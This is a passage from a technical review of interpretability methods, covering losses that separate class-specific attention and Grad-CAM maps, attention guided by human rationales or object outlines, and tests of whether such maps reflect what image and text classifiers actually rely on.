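| Confusing class, ten times fainter | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

In the overlapping case, the smaller values inside the mask are 0.8 and 0.1. Twice their sum is 1.8 and the two maps add up to 3.2, so the loss is 1.8 / 3.2 = 0.5625. Moving the confusing class's brightest cell from the first place to the third cuts the loss to 0.125.

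The last row shows an easier way to lower the penalty. Making the overlapping map ten times fainter reduces the loss even further, to 0.10, without moving anything, and the map looks the same as before once software scales it for display. The formula doesn't rescale the maps first, but a program that did would prevent this. Fainter maps usually mean lower class scores, so the penalty then mostly repeats what ordinary training does when it lowers the score of a wrong class.

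The moved map has a different problem, which is that its bright cells lie outside the mask, off the object. If the photograph shows one husky in the snow and the confusing class is "malamute", the loss is lowest when the malamute's map covers the snow, where there is no evidence for a malamute.

Wang and colleagues apply the separation loss to two layers, the last one and one further inside the network. The inner maps are finer and already overlap less, but they also pick up more background. A consistency loss pulls them back to the object:

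$$L_{\text{cons}} = 0.8 - \frac{\sum_i A^{\text{in}}_i M_i}{\sum_i A^{\text{in}}_i}$$

The fraction is the share of the inner map that falls inside the last layer's mask. If 60 percent of the inner map falls inside the mask, the loss is 0.2. The 0.8 is a constant, so it has no effect on training as the formula stands.

Grad-CAM's inner maps tended to highlight the background. Wang and colleagues attribute this to negative gradients there, so they use a variant that sets negative gradients to zero before summing the gradients for each channel. The training loss is the equally weighted sum of the classification loss, the two separation losses and the consistency loss.

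### Gains in accuracy

An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 81.70 percent of the test photographs in the CUB bird dataset. Adding the separation loss on the inner layer raised this to 85.15 percent, then adding the consistency loss raised it to 85.77 and adding the separation loss on the last layer raised it to 86.20. Most of the gain came from the inner layer. The separation loss on the last layer, whose maps people usually look at, added about 25 correct classifications out of 5,794 test photographs.

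These are the results on all five datasets, in percent. The metric is accuracy, except for PASCAL VOC, where an image can have several labels and the metric is mean average precision.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | With the added losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 72.78 | 76.11 |
| Caltech-256 | ResNet-18 | 80.01 | 81.32 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 69.51 | 69.90 |
| CUB birds | ResNet-50 | 81.7 | 86.2 |
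| CUB birds | ResNet-101 | 82.5 | 86.5 |
| PASCAL VOC 2012 | ResNet-18 | 77.44 | 83.17 |

The paper's main reported gain of 4.8 points on birds is the difference between a ResNet-101 trained with the losses and a ResNet-50 trained without them. When the same network is used with and without the losses, the gain is 4.5 or 4.0 points.

The gain was smallest on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, and largest on the bird dataset and PASCAL VOC, which have fewer than 6,000 each. A penalty that mainly reduces overfitting would produce this pattern regardless of its effect on the maps. The Caltech-256 results fit this explanation less well, because the gain was slightly larger with 60 training images per class than with 30.

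These results all concern accuracy. Wang and colleagues also report a measure of "visual confusion" on the birds, but they compute it from the probabilities of the correct class and the most confusing class. The largest gap between the two distributions grew from 0.64 to 0.74, which shows that the classifier became more decisive but not where the maps are bright.

The paper's variant of Grad-CAM scored 57.97 at outlining objects on PASCAL VOC, and Grad-CAM scored 56.65. But those maps came from a VGG-19 trained only on class labels, so the comparison tests the map formula, not the penalty. The evidence that the penalty separated the maps is a set of example pictures. In one, an ordinary network's maps highlight the same central area for "cake" and "fried egg", while the penalised network's maps highlight the fruit and cream in the middle for "cake" and the cream on the right for "fried egg".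 No deletion or insertion test shows whether those areas affected the two class scores.

Penalties of this kind make more sense when the things to be told apart are in different places, like two people standing side by side. *ODAM* (2023) explains object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find. In crowded scenes, the heatmap for one detected object leaked onto its neighbours, so training rewards similar maps for detections of the same object and separate maps for different objects. In *Forced Spatial Attention for Driver Foot Activity Classification* (2019), each class has predefined regions where the foot should be, and one part of the loss stops other classes' maps from lighting up in the correct class's region. Two dog breeds can't be separated by location in this way, because the best evidence for the rival breed is on the same dog.

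### Divisive Decisions

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *Divisive Decisions*, trained a two-class network to produce different maps for its two classes. They built on a method in which people mark the important parts of each training image, and the loss penalises the squared difference between the marked map $h$ and the correct class's activation map $t$. That method ignores the wrong class's map $f$, and they tried three ways of including it. All maps are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $f$ is subtracted from $t$ before scaling.

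The table shows what each version compares, followed by its AUROC on three tasks. AUROC is the chance that a network scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Each figure is an average over ten training runs of a DenseNet-121.

| Version | Maps that training pulls together | Chest X-rays | Iris scans | Synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $t$ and $h$ | 0.866 | 0.786 | 0.602 |
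| Difference | $t-f$ and $h$ | 0.857 | 0.770 | 0.651 |
| Per-class | $t$ and $h$; $f$ and $1-h$ | 0.856 | 0.752 | 0.651 |
| Contrast | $t$ and $h$; $f$ and $1-t$ | 0.855 | 0.790 | 0.609 |

The X-ray task was to tell normal chests from abnormal ones, using test images of the same kind as the training images. All three new versions did slightly worse than the baseline on this task. The other two tasks were harder by design. The iris networks had to spot fake or altered eyes, such as printouts and patterned contact lenses, and the test set in each run included a type of fake left out of training. The face networks trained on about 1,800 images and had to recognise the output of six image generators.

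The contrast version comes closest to an overlap penalty, because it pushes the wrong class's map toward the inverse of the correct class's map. It beat the baseline on all seven types of iris fake, but only by 0.001 to 0.006, while results varied between runs by 0.014 to 0.06. On faces, its lead came almost entirely from one generator, StarGAN, where it scored 0.452 against the baseline's 0.376, both worse than guessing.

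The difference and per-class versions gain more on faces, about 0.05. These gains came from the four generators in the StyleGAN family, and both versions did worse than the baseline on StarGAN. Piland and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on the task. They also note that their losses don't extend easily to more than two classes, where a developer has to decide which wrong classes to contrast.

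Their more interesting result came from training networks to point the correct class's map at the edges of the image without losing accuracy, much as others had trained text models to hide their evidence. This worked in most of the example pictures, but the difference map $t-f$ still highlighted the patient's chest, a medical device with its wires, or the area around the eyes. Many of the wrong class's maps also pointed to the edges. We would expect this if training had added roughly the same edge pattern to both classes, since the pattern then cancels in the subtraction and never affects the decision.

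### Separating heads instead of classes

*CARE* also penalises overlap, but between the attention heads of a single class. It extends Prompt-CAM and keeps its frozen vision transformer. If $\alpha^{y,r}$ is the map that head $r$ gives for the correct class $y$, the diversity term is the average similarity between all pairs of the $R$ heads:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{R(R-1)}\sum_{r\neq r'} \cos\!\left(\alpha^{y,r},\,\alpha^{y,r'}\right)$$

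The cosine is 1 for two identical maps and 0 for two that share no patch. A sparsity term then concentrates each of the four most strongly responding heads on fewer patches.

Neither term includes any other class. If the husky's heads mark the muzzle and the ears, and the malamute's heads do too, the diversity term is zero for both breeds and their averaged maps are the same. The two terms can make a map easier to read by giving each head its own body part, but they do not separate one breed from another.

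The ablation on birds gives reason for caution about penalties in general, because adding only the diversity and sparsity terms to Prompt-CAM lowered accuracy from 74.1 to 73.4 percent. Nearly all of the full method's improvement came from a teacher network, used only in training, that passes on information from the transformer's earlier layers. The teacher alone raised accuracy to 78.3 percent, and adding both terms raised it to 78.5. A plain linear classifier on the same frozen transformer scored 89.6.

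Unlike the earlier experiments, this one includes insertion and deletion tests. The insertion score rose from 0.79 for Prompt-CAM to 0.86 on pets, and from 0.68 to 0.83 on dogs. The deletion score barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.39 on pets and from 0.31 to 0.29 on dogs, and got slightly worse on birds. A network that is generally more confident also gets a higher insertion score, so the larger insertion gains may come partly from the teacher. Each test follows only one class at a time, so it can't show whether the maps of two classes became more distinct for good reason.

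### Attention weights in text models

Penalties on overlap between the attention weights of competing text classes seem to be very rare. They apply only to models with per-label attention, because a classifier with one set of weights for all classes has nothing to separate. The published penalties mostly separate aspects, which are the topics a review covers, such as food and service.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *CAN*, studied models that give each aspect its own attention weights and then predict whether the review is positive, neutral or negative about it. They put the weights into a table $M$ with one column per aspect and added the penalty

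$$R = \left\lVert M^\top M - I \right\rVert$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The entry of $M^\top M$ for food and service multiplies the two weights of each word and adds up the products, and the penalty pushes it toward zero. The entry for food with itself adds up the squared weights, and pushing that toward one concentrates the weight on very few words.

Hu and colleagues used only the concentrating part of the penalty on reviews in which opinions about different aspects overlap. In the sentence "I was highly disappointed by their service and food", for example, the same words express both opinions, so separating the weights would be a mistake. The researchers read the reviews that mention several aspects and marked the ones with overlapping opinions. In about 85 percent of the multi-aspect sentences, the opinions didn't overlap. This is the only penalty here that makes an exception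 for shared evidence, and it needed human labels to do so.

Accuracy improved on restaurant reviews from two years:

| Training | 2014 reviews | 2015 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82.18 | 74.56 |
| Concentration only | 81.97 | 77.28 |
| Concentration and separation | 83.33 | 78.58 |

Adding the separation penalty to the concentration penalty raised the score by about 1.3 points on both the 2014 and 2015 reviews. The effect was less consistent when the model also learned to detect which aspects a review mentions. With penalties on both tasks, adding separation raised the score from 83.23 to 84.28 on the 2014 reviews but lowered it from 78.22 to 77.51 on the 2015 reviews.

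Lin, Sun and Wang (2022), in *Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis through EDU-level Attentions*, applied the same penalty to whole clauses, assuming that a clause usually expresses an opinion about one aspect. Removing the penalty lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 4.9 points across five test sets. The largest drop was on a set with only 41 labels, where it amounts to a difference of two labels. *Toward Tag-free Aspect Based Sentiment Analysis* (2020) adds a similar term to keep the attention of different aspects from overlapping. These experiments measured accuracy and produced example heatmaps, but did not test what the predictions depended on.

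Aspects are also an easier case than classes. A review can be positive about the food and negative about the service, usually because of different words, whereas the classes "positive" and "negative" are competing labels for the same sentence.

In hospital coding, where each code has its own attention, one published penalty encourages overlap between similar codes. *Medical code prediction with multi-view convolution and description-regularized label-dependent attention* (2018) pulls each code's attention parameters toward a vector computed from the code's written description, so codes with similar descriptions end up with similar attention. This is meant to help rare codes, which have too few examples to learn from, and a penalty on overlap would take that help away.

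Other text methods separate classes without comparing positions. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) trains a network to select words that support a given class, such as "positive". A second selector looks in negative reviews for words that would pass as support for "positive", while a third network learns to tell the two selections apart. "Film" is a poor choice for the first selector, because negative reviews contain the word just as often and the second selector can copy it. "Charming" is harder to copy because it is less common in negative reviews. In a simplified setting where words occur independently, Chang and colleagues prove that the best selection consists of words more common in the class than outside it. With two classes, no word can be more common in each class than in the other, so the selections don't overlap.

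*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) trains one transformer to classify a text and to produce a separate mask over its words for each class. For each correct class, the transformer processes the text twice more, once with only the words the mask selects and once without them. The loss is lower when the selected words give the right label and the remaining words no longer support the class. The classifier learns only from complete texts, so this loss changes the masks to fit the classifier's decisions. If two labels of a document rest on the same sentence, both masks can include it without raising the loss, whereas an overlap penalty would discourage this.

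### Better evidence or a better picture

When a penalty makes the maps for two classes look different, either the network has learned to use different evidence for each class, or it still uses the same evidence and only the maps have changed.

The accuracy gains suggest that the penalties improve the evidence a network uses, not only its attention maps. Wang and colleagues gained hundreds of correct predictions across their datasets, and a change to the maps alone would have left every prediction the same. On the bird images, most of the gain came from the penalty on an inner layer, where the network is still forming its features. A network that can't rely on the same bird's head for two species plausibly learns something about the wings as well. The argument is stronger for architectures that compute the score directly from the map. In SCOUTER, a class's score depends only on its own weights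 and a total that all classes share, so changing the weights changes the evidence.

But maps can separate without any prediction changing. Suppose the Grad-CAM maps at the muzzle, ears and snow are 12, 9 and 0 for the husky and 12, 6 and 0 for the malamute, which gives a separation loss of 0.92. Subtracting the malamute's channel weights from those of every class in the network leaves all probabilities the same, as with the class vectors earlier. The husky's map becomes 0, 3 and 0, the malamute's becomes blank, and the separation loss falls to zero. The husky's map no longer shows the muzzle, although covering the muzzle lowers the husky's probability relative to, for example, a sofa's exactly as much as before.

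*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that adding the same function of the input to every class score can change the gradients of the individual scores arbitrarily without changing the predictions or the loss. The ordinary training loss therefore does not counteract a penalty that favors such a change.

A network can also lower the overlap penalty by shifting a class's map away from shared evidence that it still uses. Each cell in the last layer of a convolutional network draws on a wide area of the image, so the malamute's map can shift to the cell beside the muzzle while the score still depends on the muzzle. Similarly, when a penalty kept recurrent text models from attending to gendered words, the models attended to other words while their predictions still depended on the gendered ones.

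Higher accuracy doesn't show that such a penalty works as intended, because accuracy can improve for unrelated reasons. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined two methods that train a network to answer questions about images by relying on regions that people had marked. One of them, SCR, also penalises the network if the region that matters most for the right answer matters even more for a wrong one. On a test set built to defeat networks that guess from the question alone, SCR raised accuracy from 40.1 to 49.1 percent. It reached 49.2 percent when the irrelevant regions were marked instead, and 49.1 percent with random regions. Training the network to score every answer as zero on 1 percent of the data, with no marked regions, gave 48.9 percent.

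Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods worked by weakening what the network had memorised, and training accuracy did fall, from 84.0 to 75.9 percent for SCR. The marked regions had some effect, since networks trained on the relevant ones more often relied on a relevant region when they answered correctly. But 80 percent of SCR's correct answers still depended most on a region outside the three most relevant. The parallel with the bird photographs is imperfect, because these methods lowered accuracy on an ordinary test set, whereas Wang and colleagues' losses raised it. Still, a gain in accuracy does not prove that the guidance worked as intended.

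*Attri-Net* (2024) is a classifier that builds a map for each disease. Versions trained with different combinations of losses classified about equally well, but their maps looked very different and varied widely in how sensitive they were to the class.

Wang and colleagues' penalty probably changed what their networks learned, because the predictions changed. It is unclear whether the new maps reflect that change or are merely further apart. The second possibility is most likely for the single-object photographs in most of their datasets.

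### Measurements that would tell them apart

Four measurements would help considerably to answer this question. Apart from the one-class tests in *CARE*, the penalty experiments above include none of them.

If a penalised network's maps highlight the muzzle for "husky" and the ears for "malamute", a deletion test can check whether the scores depend on separate evidence. The test blurs the muzzle and measures how each breed's score changes relative to the average score of unrelated classes, which cancels any shift common to all scores. If the evidence has separated, only the husky score falls relative to that average. If both fall, the malamute score still depends on the muzzle, and the malamute map is missing evidence. Running the same test on a network trained without the penalty gives a baseline. Each network also needs its own comparison with regions blurred in random order, since networks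 differ in how badly missing pixels disturb them.

**Overlap on held-out classes.** A developer can train the network on all classes but apply the penalty to only some of them, then compare the maps for pairs of unpenalised classes on new images. If the maps separate only between penalised classes, this suggests that training adjusted those maps one by one. If they also separate between unpenalised classes, and the deletion test results are consistent with this, the features themselves have probably become more specific.

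Less overlap isn't always better, so part of the test should use inputs with a known answer, such as the digit collections described earlier, where accurate maps for two classes can share a digit.

**Retraining with shuffled labels.** In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) trained networks on randomly permuted labels until they had memorised more than 95 percent of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps can't show a real relationship between images and classes. They compared its maps with those of a normally trained network to see which methods respond to what the network learned. Grad-CAM's maps changed and became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and its map would have looked convincing to someone who saw only that one.

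One test of an overlap penalty compares two networks trained with it, one on real labels and one on shuffled labels. If the maps of competing classes on new images are as far apart with shuffled labels as with real ones, the penalty is producing the separation without help from evidence about the classes.

A test of overlap should include images with more than one object, because when an image shows a single object, every map is likely to be bright in the same place. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the related test with random weights depends on the task and the data. Guided backpropagation passed a modified version of that test in which each image held several objects and only one determined the label.

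A control experiment modeled on work by Shrestha and colleagues can test whether an overlap penalty helps by resolving confusion between similar classes. One network is trained to separate the correct class from the class most easily confused with it, another to separate it from a randomly chosen class, and a third to avoid a random pattern. If accuracy improves equally in all three, the improvement comes from the added constraint instead.

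## Training attention toward marked or attributed evidence

An overlap penalty compares the attention maps of two classes, while other training methods compare one map with a reference, such as the words an annotator underlined. These other methods do not push the maps of different classes apart, so they can show how much class specificity comes from better evidence alone. The experiments measured accuracy, faithfulness or plausibility for one class at a time, so conclusions about class specificity depend largely on whether the reference changes with the class.

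### Words that annotators marked

Annotators who label a text can also mark the words that justify the label, known as a rationale. Attention regularisation adds a term to the training loss that grows as the attention weights move away from the marks. One common version uses the squared difference:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i - r_i)^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the attention weight of word $i$, usually from the [CLS] token, $r_i$ is the target for that weight, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Many studies compute the targets with a softmax over the marks. For the review "I hate this movie", with only "hate" marked, the target is 0.48 for "hate" and 0.17 for each other word. The marks have less influence in long texts. In a 200-word review with 20 marked words, those 20 words together get only 23 percent of the target.

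Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, trained BERT and the newer DeBERTa on film reviews, hate speech and opinions about political topics. They tried five loss terms, and none was consistently best. They also tried three targets for attention: the words annotators had marked, the same number of random words (unmarked where possible), and all words equally.

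Guided training improved F1 most when the networks had only 100 or 200 training texts. Random words often helped as much as the annotators' marks, while guiding the networks toward equal attention worked about as well as no guidance. Herrewijnen and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Ordinary BERT began to overfit after about 100 steps, but the guided networks did not, whether they were guided by the annotators' marks or by random words. They conclude that guidance helps mostly by adding noise that hinders overfitting.

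The annotators' marks did have an advantage when the training data contained a strong shortcut. In some of 500 film reviews, the researchers changed the end punctuation to exclamation marks for positive reviews and question marks for negative ones. They tested the networks on reviews with the opposite punctuation and on unaltered reviews. The table gives F1 scores for one loss term per network.

| Network and target | Opposite punctuation, 25% of training altered | Opposite punctuation, 75% altered | Unaltered reviews, 75% altered |
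|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no guidance | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| BERT, random words | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| BERT, annotators' marks | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| DeBERTa, no guidance | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| DeBERTa, random words | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| DeBERTa, annotators' marks | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.94 |

The random words never included the altered punctuation, so the marks helped in some way besides steering attention away from it. But BERT still mostly followed the punctuation when it conflicted with the marks.

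The benefit also varies between models. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested attention regularisation on 14 versions of six tasks with four small language models. It raised the average F1 in six to eight of the 14 for each model, but the gain was consistent across training runs in only five cases for BERT and none for GPT-Neo. The largest gain they highlight was for BERT in recognising arguments, where F1 rose by 14 percent on unfamiliar topics and 1 percent on familiar ones.

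### Marks for the correct label only

Annotators mark the words that support the label they chose. An annotator who labels "minister praises striker" as sport would naturally mark "striker". Suppose training then moves the attention weights on the three words from 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. With the same word vectors as before, the score for politics falls to −0.5, the score for sport rises to 3.1, and the probability of sport rises from 60 to 97 percent.

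The heatmap now explains "sport" better but "politics" worse, because it highlights "striker", which counts against politics, and "minister" has almost disappeared. Ordinary attention at least showed both words. The network never learns what a map for politics should show on this headline, and its single set of weights couldn't produce a separate map for each class.

A new headline also has no label, so to highlight only the evidence for the correct class, the network has to form a tentative prediction before it finishes computing the attention weights. Brinner and Zarrieß describe an extreme version of this problem in models that select words first and classify afterwards. The selector can encode its own decision in the words it chooses, leaving the classifier with no significant reasoning to do.

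Some classes have no marked evidence. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) uses human rationales to guide BERT's attention on HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 posts labelled normal, offensive or hate speech. The extra loss applies only to offensive and hateful posts, so it doesn't teach the model what evidence for "normal" looks like. The marks on a hateful post also may not distinguish hate speech from offensive language, because annotators mark what justifies their label, not what rules out the other.

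Models with a separate map for each class partly avoid this limitation. They can learn the politics map from politics headlines and apply it to sport headlines, but marks for the correct label never correct the politics map on those headlines. The same gap can occur without human marks. In Brinner and Zarrieß's model, the loss terms that train each class's mask to select words cover only the correct labels. In a negative review with one compliment, they don't train the "positive" mask either to select the compliment or to stay blank. Training it on such reviews would require annotators to mark evidence for the wrong classes too, or to record that there is none.

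### Plausible maps over the same decision

Guidance makes maps look more like human explanations almost by definition, since the loss rewards that resemblance. People in the 2019 study *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* also judged that guided explanations supported the model's decisions better. Neither finding establishes whether the decision depends on the highlighted words.

Eilertsen and colleagues guided just one of BERT's 144 attention heads. A score for overlap with the annotators' marks rose from 0.130 for ordinary BERT attention to 0.539, while F1 on the classification task barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.682. One measure of faithfulness got slightly worse, as removing the highlighted words lowered the model's confidence less than before (0.417 against 0.447). The other improved, as keeping only those words preserved the model's confidence better. The abstract calls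 the explanations more faithful, but only the second result supports that.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested more directly whether guidance changes what a model relies on in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. They guided a transformer trained on short film reviews, then explained it with methods that the loss did not use. The first five rows of the table show how well each method's ranking matches the annotators' marks, with a score of 50 meaning chance. ALTI and DecompX trace each word's contribution through all the layers.

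| Measure | No guidance | Last-layer attention guided | Attention rollout guided, with a strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Input × gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX with the classifier | 58.5 | 58.4 | 76.9 |
| F1, short film reviews | 94.4 | 94.3 | 91.1 |
| F1, longer film reviews from another source | 91.0 | 93.1 | 89.6 |

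Guiding the last layer's attention more than doubled its plausibility and changed the other methods' rankings little or not at all. The [CLS] vector has already collected evidence in earlier layers, and a skip connection carries that evidence past the last attention step. Training can therefore change the last layer's attention weights to reduce the loss while the decision still depends on the same words.

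Rollout combines the attention of every layer, which leaves the network less room to match the marked words without relying on them. Ordinary guidance raised rollout's score only from 27.9 to 28.7, and the researchers had to require a low explanation loss to move it further toward the marks. Every method's ranking then moved toward the marks, so the network probably relied more on those words, but its F1 fell by about three points on the short reviews. Most of the accuracy gains on unfamiliar reviews came from networks that had not learned to rely more on the marked words.

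Herrewijnen and colleagues likewise found that networks whose attention matched the marked evidence better did not have SHAP explanations that matched it better. The SHAP explanations also did not show the networks' reduced dependence on punctuation, which was visible in the F1 scores, so attributions can stay the same even when a model has changed.

*Learning to Explain* (2026) argues that plausibility is the more principled standard in high-stakes uses, partly because deletion tests create unnatural inputs by removing words. Its method, ExpNet, learns from human marks which attention patterns correspond to important words. The objection to deletion tests is fair, but an explainer trained to reproduce human marks might highlight "hate" even when the classifier relied on the punctuation.

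### Simpler networks and automatic targets

A recurrent network whose classifier receives only the attention-weighted average has no skip connection around the attention step. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to guide such networks on restaurant reviews, HateXplain and e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

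| Extra loss | Plausibility | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the weights, which penalises spreading attention over many words | rose on hate speech and sentence pairs, mixed results on reviews | fell quickly when the penalty was strong |
| Distance from automatic targets that favour nouns, verbs and adjectives | rose on reviews and sentence pairs, little change on hate speech | stable |
| Mismatch with the annotators' marks | rose on all three | fell on sentence pairs, otherwise preserved |

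For the third loss, the researchers didn't compare the marks with the softmax weights, because that had failed in practice. They passed each raw attention number through a sigmoid to get $\beta_i$, and measured its overlap with the marks $r_i$, each 0 or 1:

$$J = \frac{\sum_i \beta_i r_i}{\sum_i \beta_i + \sum_i r_i - \sum_i \beta_i r_i}$$

The paper prints $J$ itself as the loss, but lowering $J$ would push attention away from the marks, so the training presumably minimised $1-J$.

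Only the annotators' marks depend on the class, and they depend only on the correct one. The entropy penalty does not compare attention with any reference. On one sentence pair about two children on a rug, a strong penalty left only "with" highlighted in one sentence and "rug" in the other. For classification, the automatic targets weight a word by how often annotators marked it in the dataset, so "slow" gets the same priority in a complaint about the service as in praise for slow-cooked lamb.

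Plausibility fell as the networks grew from one recurrent layer to three and five, whichever loss the researchers used. This fits Tutek and Šnajder's finding that word vectors take in information from neighbouring words, which leaves fewer differences between the vectors for attention to pick out. Nguyen and colleagues did not test faithfulness, and a recurrent network can attend to the marked words while storing evidence from other words in their vectors.

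### Outlines of objects

For images, the reference can be a segmentation mask, an outline of the object that people have usually checked. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, compute a Grad-CAM map for the correct class of each training image and add

$$\lambda\,(m_{\text{out}} - m_{\text{in}})$$

to the loss, where $m_{\text{in}}$ is the map's average value inside the outline and $m_{\text{out}}$ its average outside. They trained six networks, including convolutional ones and transformers, on breast ultrasound scans, 37 breeds of cat and dog, and 102 kinds of flower.

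The maps matched the outlines far better. For ResNet-18 on the pets, the overlap rose from 10.8 to 67.2 percent. Hundal and colleagues also report that faithfulness improved by over 35 percent, but this figure compares CAMAL with networks guided by CLIP, a model trained to match images with text:

| Comparison | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| CAMAL against CLIP guidance | 39% lower | 35.3% higher |
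| CAMAL against ordinary training | 13.6% lower | 6.4% higher |

On the pet images, the CLIP-guided networks' maps overlapped the pets' outlines by only 2.5 to 5.1 percent, less than ordinary training achieved for five of the six networks. The second row is therefore the better estimate of what CAMAL adds. It shows a real improvement, although plausibility improved much more than faithfulness. Because the test alters the pixels themselves, it gives stronger evidence of changed reliance than most text studies do.

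CAMAL had higher average accuracy than ordinary training in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset, by up to 12 points on the ultrasound scans. It was more accurate than CLIP guidance in only nine. As with random words in text, accuracy seems to depend little on whether the guidance points to the right place.

An outline drawn around a dog also doesn't depend on its breed. Suppose a husky's outline contains two equal areas, the muzzle and the ears, and only the ears distinguish it from a malamute. A map that is fully bright on the ears and dark elsewhere averages 0.5 inside the outline, while one that is fully bright on both areas averages 1. The loss is therefore lower for the map that includes the muzzle, which is evidence both breeds share. In the ultrasound scans, the outline shows where a lesion is but not what makes it benign or malignant, and a normal scan has no lesion to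 outline.

Hundal and colleagues want maps to cover the whole object because a network that depends on a small part of it may be unreliable. This goal is reasonable for accuracy but conflicts with explaining a choice between similar classes. The loss also does not use the maps of the wrong classes, whereas *Divisive Decisions* combined human marks with the wrong class's map.

### Word scores learned from the task

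Some earlier methods derive their guidance automatically. Task-Scaling, which Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, introduced, gives every word in the vocabulary a learned score $s_i$ that ignores the surrounding text. In the simplest version, the network multiplies the word's embedding (its initial vector) by one learned number and adds up the components. The class score becomes

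$$y_c = \sum_i \alpha_i\, s_i\,(w_c^\top h_i) + b_c$$

The scores have no class index, so "minister" has the same $s_i$ for politics and sport. They can also be negative, so a word with a large attention weight can now have a contribution that has changed sign.

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested Task-Scaling with five kinds of network on five datasets, and F1 hardly changed. They deleted words in order of importance and recorded how often deleting the top word changed the predicted class, and what share of the words they had to delete to change it. The results below are for the simplest version of Task-Scaling with additive attention, the kind in the simple classifier.

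| Ranking | Top word changes the class, without → with scaling | Share of words removed, without → with scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8.4% → 7.3% | 0.44 → 0.39 |
| Gradient for the predicted class | 8.2% → 10.2% | 0.36 → 0.21 |
| Attention × gradient | 11.7% → 14.0% | 0.32 → 0.17 |

Only the rankings that use the class show large gains. The gradient of the score with respect to an attention weight is $s_i(w_c^\top h_i)$, which contains both the new word score $s_i$ and the class evidence $w_c^\top h_i$, while the attention weight contains neither. Task information thus made the evidence easier to find, but rankings still needed the class gradient to identify it.

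In their BERT experiments, Chrysostomou and Aletras placed an attention layer on top of the network and left its internal attention for future work. Later studies of that internal attention, such as Ferreira and colleagues', found that attention in the last layer can change without much effect on the decision. Brinner and Zarrieß's masks add the class index that attention lacks.

### Marks corrected by counterfactual tests

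A second automatic signal comes from testing what the model does without a word. Choi, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Less is More*, begin with the review "this place is small and crowded but the service is quick". An annotator who labels it negative would mark "crowded", while a general list of sentiment words would include "quick" as well. Such a list is nearly free, so their method, SANA, starts from one and corrects it for each text:

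1. Mark every word that appears in a sentiment dictionary, or every named entity for news, and train the network's attention toward the marks.
2. Set one marked word's attention weight to zero, rescale the others and rerun the final layer.
3. If the class probabilities move by less than 0.3 in total variation distance, halve the word's mark.
4. Retrain with the corrected marks, and repeat up to five times.

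The corrected marks depend on the text but not on a class. In "minister praises striker", removing either noun changes the probability of sport by more than 0.3, but in opposite directions. Both words pass the test because it ignores the direction of the change. Recording the signed change for each class would have given class-specific marks from the same calculation.

The recurrent networks became more accurate, though they remained behind BERT:

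| Training | Short film reviews | IMDB | Baseball or hockey posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.96 | 88.07 | 86.04 |
| Uncorrected marks | 85.12 | 89.30 | 87.19 |
| Corrected marks | 85.72 | 90.10 | 89.13 |

Shuffling the attention weights also changed the outputs more after SANA, which suggests that the weights mattered more to the decision. Part of this effect may come from SANA sharpening its targets in each round, since shuffling changes sharply peaked weights more.

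Later work often returned to marks on individual texts. Kamp and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Stacey, Belinkov and Rei used human explanations to improve models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, including on unfamiliar data. The comparison with random words came only in 2026. Choi and colleagues did not make that comparison, but training toward the network's own ordinary attention lowered accuracy on all three of their datasets, so at least some of their gain probably came from the content of the marks.

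## Whether class-specific explanations help people

A heatmap can show exactly what a network used for a class, and people may still learn nothing from it. Testing whether heatmaps help requires studies in which people use them to do a task. Most such studies gave participants one heatmap per image, for a single class, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether separate maps for each class are useful.

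### Naming the class from its map

In the Grad-CAM study, 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, looked at maps made from photographs that each contained exactly two labelled kinds of object. Each photograph had one map for each kind. The workers saw one map at a time and were asked which of the two objects it depicted. For each method, they gave nine answers on each of 90 pairs of photograph and class.

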